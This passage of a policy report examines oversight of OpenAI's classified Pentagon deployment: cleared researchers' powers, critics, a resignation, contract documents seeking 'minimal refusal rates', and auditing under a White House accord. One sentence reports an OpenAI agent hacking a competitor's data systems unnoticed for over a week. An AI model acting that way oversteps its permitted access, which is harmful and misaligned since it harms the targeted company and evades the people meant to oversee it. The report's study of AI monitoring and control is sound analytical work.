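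If she concludes that the unit is breaking the terms, she would need authority to stop it. That authority could be narrow, allowing her to suspend the sorting of phone data for three days while officials investigate, but not to switch off the model for a unit under fire. The military would be far more likely to accept that than a general veto over its operations.

A cleared safety researcher's manager might overrule her, perhaps because he is also responsible for keeping the customer happy. She would then need to be able to appeal to a more senior person with a clearance, preferably one who isn't responsible for sales. Roy Woodruff had a cleared superior when he tried to correct false claims about the X-ray laser, but that superior blocked his letter.

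Finally, she would need to be free to report the breach outside the company without losing her job or her clearance.

| What she would need | Do OpenAI's published terms show it? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of actual use | Partly. OpenAI runs classifiers and says it can independently verify its red lines | Whether anyone at OpenAI can read the requests or the alerts |
| Authority to stop a use | Only for the company, which controls its safety software and can end the contract after a breach | Whether a researcher can suspend anything |
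| A cleared superior to appeal to | No | Who would hear her objection, and whether that person also answers for sales |
| Freedom to report a breach | No | Whether OpenAI has promised not to punish her |

On paper, OpenAI's terms are clearly better than Claude Gov's on the first two points, because Anthropic had neither a safeguard that could intervene nor a way to update one. But the power to end the contract isn't much use in a case like this, because no company is likely to give up its place on the military's networks over 40 requests.

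The other two conditions don't depend entirely on the agreement. A company with a facility clearance must have a cleared senior manager, so there should be at least one senior person she could raise the matter with. Federal whistleblower law would also protect some reports to an inspector general or Congress. OpenAI may have gone further in its internal rules or in unpublished parts of the contract. It could probably say whether it has without disclosing secrets, since a sentence such as "our cleared researchers can suspend a use for 72 hours" reveals nothing about an operation.

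### What critics said about the deal

Most of the criticism in March was about what counts as lawful. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years "had a legal memo saying it complied", as Glover reported. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, said the NSA uses Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities cited in OpenAI's contract, to collect Americans' communications by tapping lines abroad. The March 2 amendment partly addressed this concern by excluding the NSA, though OpenAI can still sign a separate agreement with the agency.

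This criticism matters for the cleared researcher because she can enforce only the limits in the contract. If government lawyers decide that sorting the phone data is lawful and not "deliberate" tracking, she may have no breach to report. She could still tell her managers that the sorting is a bad idea, but that would be an ordinary policy objection to work she can't discuss with most of her colleagues.

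Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that the vague wording lets the company's leaders avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon uses the model lawfully "without OpenAI leadership's knowledge". Her argument would be weaker if cleared researchers could see how the Pentagon actually uses the model and report it to leadership. If they can't, their presence could make the problem worse, because leaders could still reassure worried staff that experts are watching.

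An unnamed source told The Verge that the cloud-only rule offers little protection, because mass surveillance needs the cloud anyway. Much of the work that leads up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking a target, can also happen there. The rule does seem weak as a limit on uses, since it would stop the military from installing the model in a drone but not from using it to choose where the drone goes. It may be more valuable for oversight, because a model on servers that run OpenAI's safety software is much easier to monitor than a copy inside a weapon.

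Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that critics were focusing too much on a single contract clause. She said the department had never asked OpenAI to change how its models behave. According to her, it was happy for the company to build any model it liked and decide what the model would refuse, but would not let a usage policy govern military operations. She argued that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". Anthropic's experience with Claude Gov supports her argument, since the company had strict clauses but no way to check whether they were followed.

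Technical controls can still miss things. Groz reported that an OpenAI agent hacked a competitor's data systems in the summer of 2026 and that more than a week passed before anyone noticed. No secrecy rules would have stopped OpenAI's staff from looking into that incident, but fewer people could look into one on a classified network.

Amodei was harsher in an internal memo of February 27, which the news site The Information published. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The memo is not strong evidence about how well OpenAI's terms work, because Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the customer and he wrote it before OpenAI had published them.

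### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on March 7, five days after the company amended its Pentagon deal. She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She also expressed deep respect for Altman.

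Kalinowski's main complaint was about how OpenAI had made the decision. She wrote that the company had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", in a post quoted in The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* quotes her as calling it "a governance concern first and foremost". Her complaint has some support, since OpenAI had to tighten the surveillance language within days of announcing the deal.

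An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the agreement offers a workable path for responsible national security uses while making the company's red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The second red line is broader than the contract language OpenAI published, which bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

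OpenAI also corrected press accounts of her job, saying in a statement that she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division but was not a researcher and did not run the division (The Decoder, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). So she probably had no special knowledge of the safety software, and nothing public suggests that she worked on the classified deployment.

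### What has come out since

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 raised a new doubt about how much control OpenAI has. An updated version of its July 2025 deal with the Pentagon contained the request for "minimal refusal rates". According to Biddle, OpenAI and the government appeared to agree to that version in a separate document dated February 6, three weeks before the classified agreement.

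OpenAI said the version was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include that wording. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.

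OpenAI could be right, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. Either way, the papers show somebody in the department wanted the wording. That fits poorly with Mulligan's account, in which the customer did not mind how often the model refused. A cleared safety researcher would be working with officials who may count each refusal as a defect, including some she thinks are correct.

The papers also suggest that company engineers work very closely with the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance and targeting. This closeness could help a safety researcher hear about faults early from people who trust her, but it could also make her reluctant to stop something those people need soon.

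No public account seems to describe what OpenAI's cleared safety researchers have done since March. OpenAI has not said what they can see or whether they have ever stopped a use of its models. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that a military version of ChatGPT launched on August 31 after months of security testing, but only for unclassified work. The launch therefore does not show how the classified arrangement works.

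### Will the new auditors see classified work?

Outside auditors could check whether the cleared researchers have any real power. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). The accord calls for four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

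In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to hold their board committees' first meetings by January 31, 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord's controls are supposed to cover models during both training and deployment, which on a plain reading includes classified deployments. But auditors won't get access to classified work automatically, and neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions any arrangement for giving it to them.

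An auditing firm and its staff would need clearances, but a voluntary accord is not a classified contract under which the firm could be sponsored. The War Department would therefore probably have to write the audit into its agreements with the AI companies. An auditor who started the process on December 31 and waited the average 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance would receive it on August 31, 2027. A firm that already does defence work could start sooner, but it might not want to embarrass the department that pays for much of its other business.

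Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a more general gap in the accord, which does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai has an interest in the matter because she runs a firm that sells AI audits. She warns that if an audit leaves out a major risk, customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. This could easily happen with classified work, where an auditor might approve OpenAI's controls after testing only the public ones and few readers would notice the difference.

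Anthropic is going further than the accord by bringing in evaluators from the consultancy Accenture, who will work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Employee-level access would be of little use for evaluating classified work, because most employees have no clearance.

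The internal teams have a better chance, since a company could put its cleared researchers on them. The board committees may be harder to inform, because if their independent members have no clearance, an internal team could tell them that it had found a serious problem in a military deployment, but perhaps not what the problem was.

The officials who could fix this by getting a few auditors cleared are already involved. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines, and his office sets many of the rules for people with clearances. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is one of the vice chairs. He may not want to invite outsiders to question how the military uses its models.

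Even without clearances, auditors could learn a good deal from figures that reveal nothing about an operation. They could ask how many cleared safety researchers a company has, how many alerts those researchers read last quarter, how often they asked the military to stop something, and how often the military complied. If a company reported that its researchers had read no alerts, the auditors would know that the safeguard wasn't working.

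Even that check would not apply to some of the military's suppliers. Of the eight companies that the War Department named in May for its classified networks, only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are covered by the accord. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection have not signed it.
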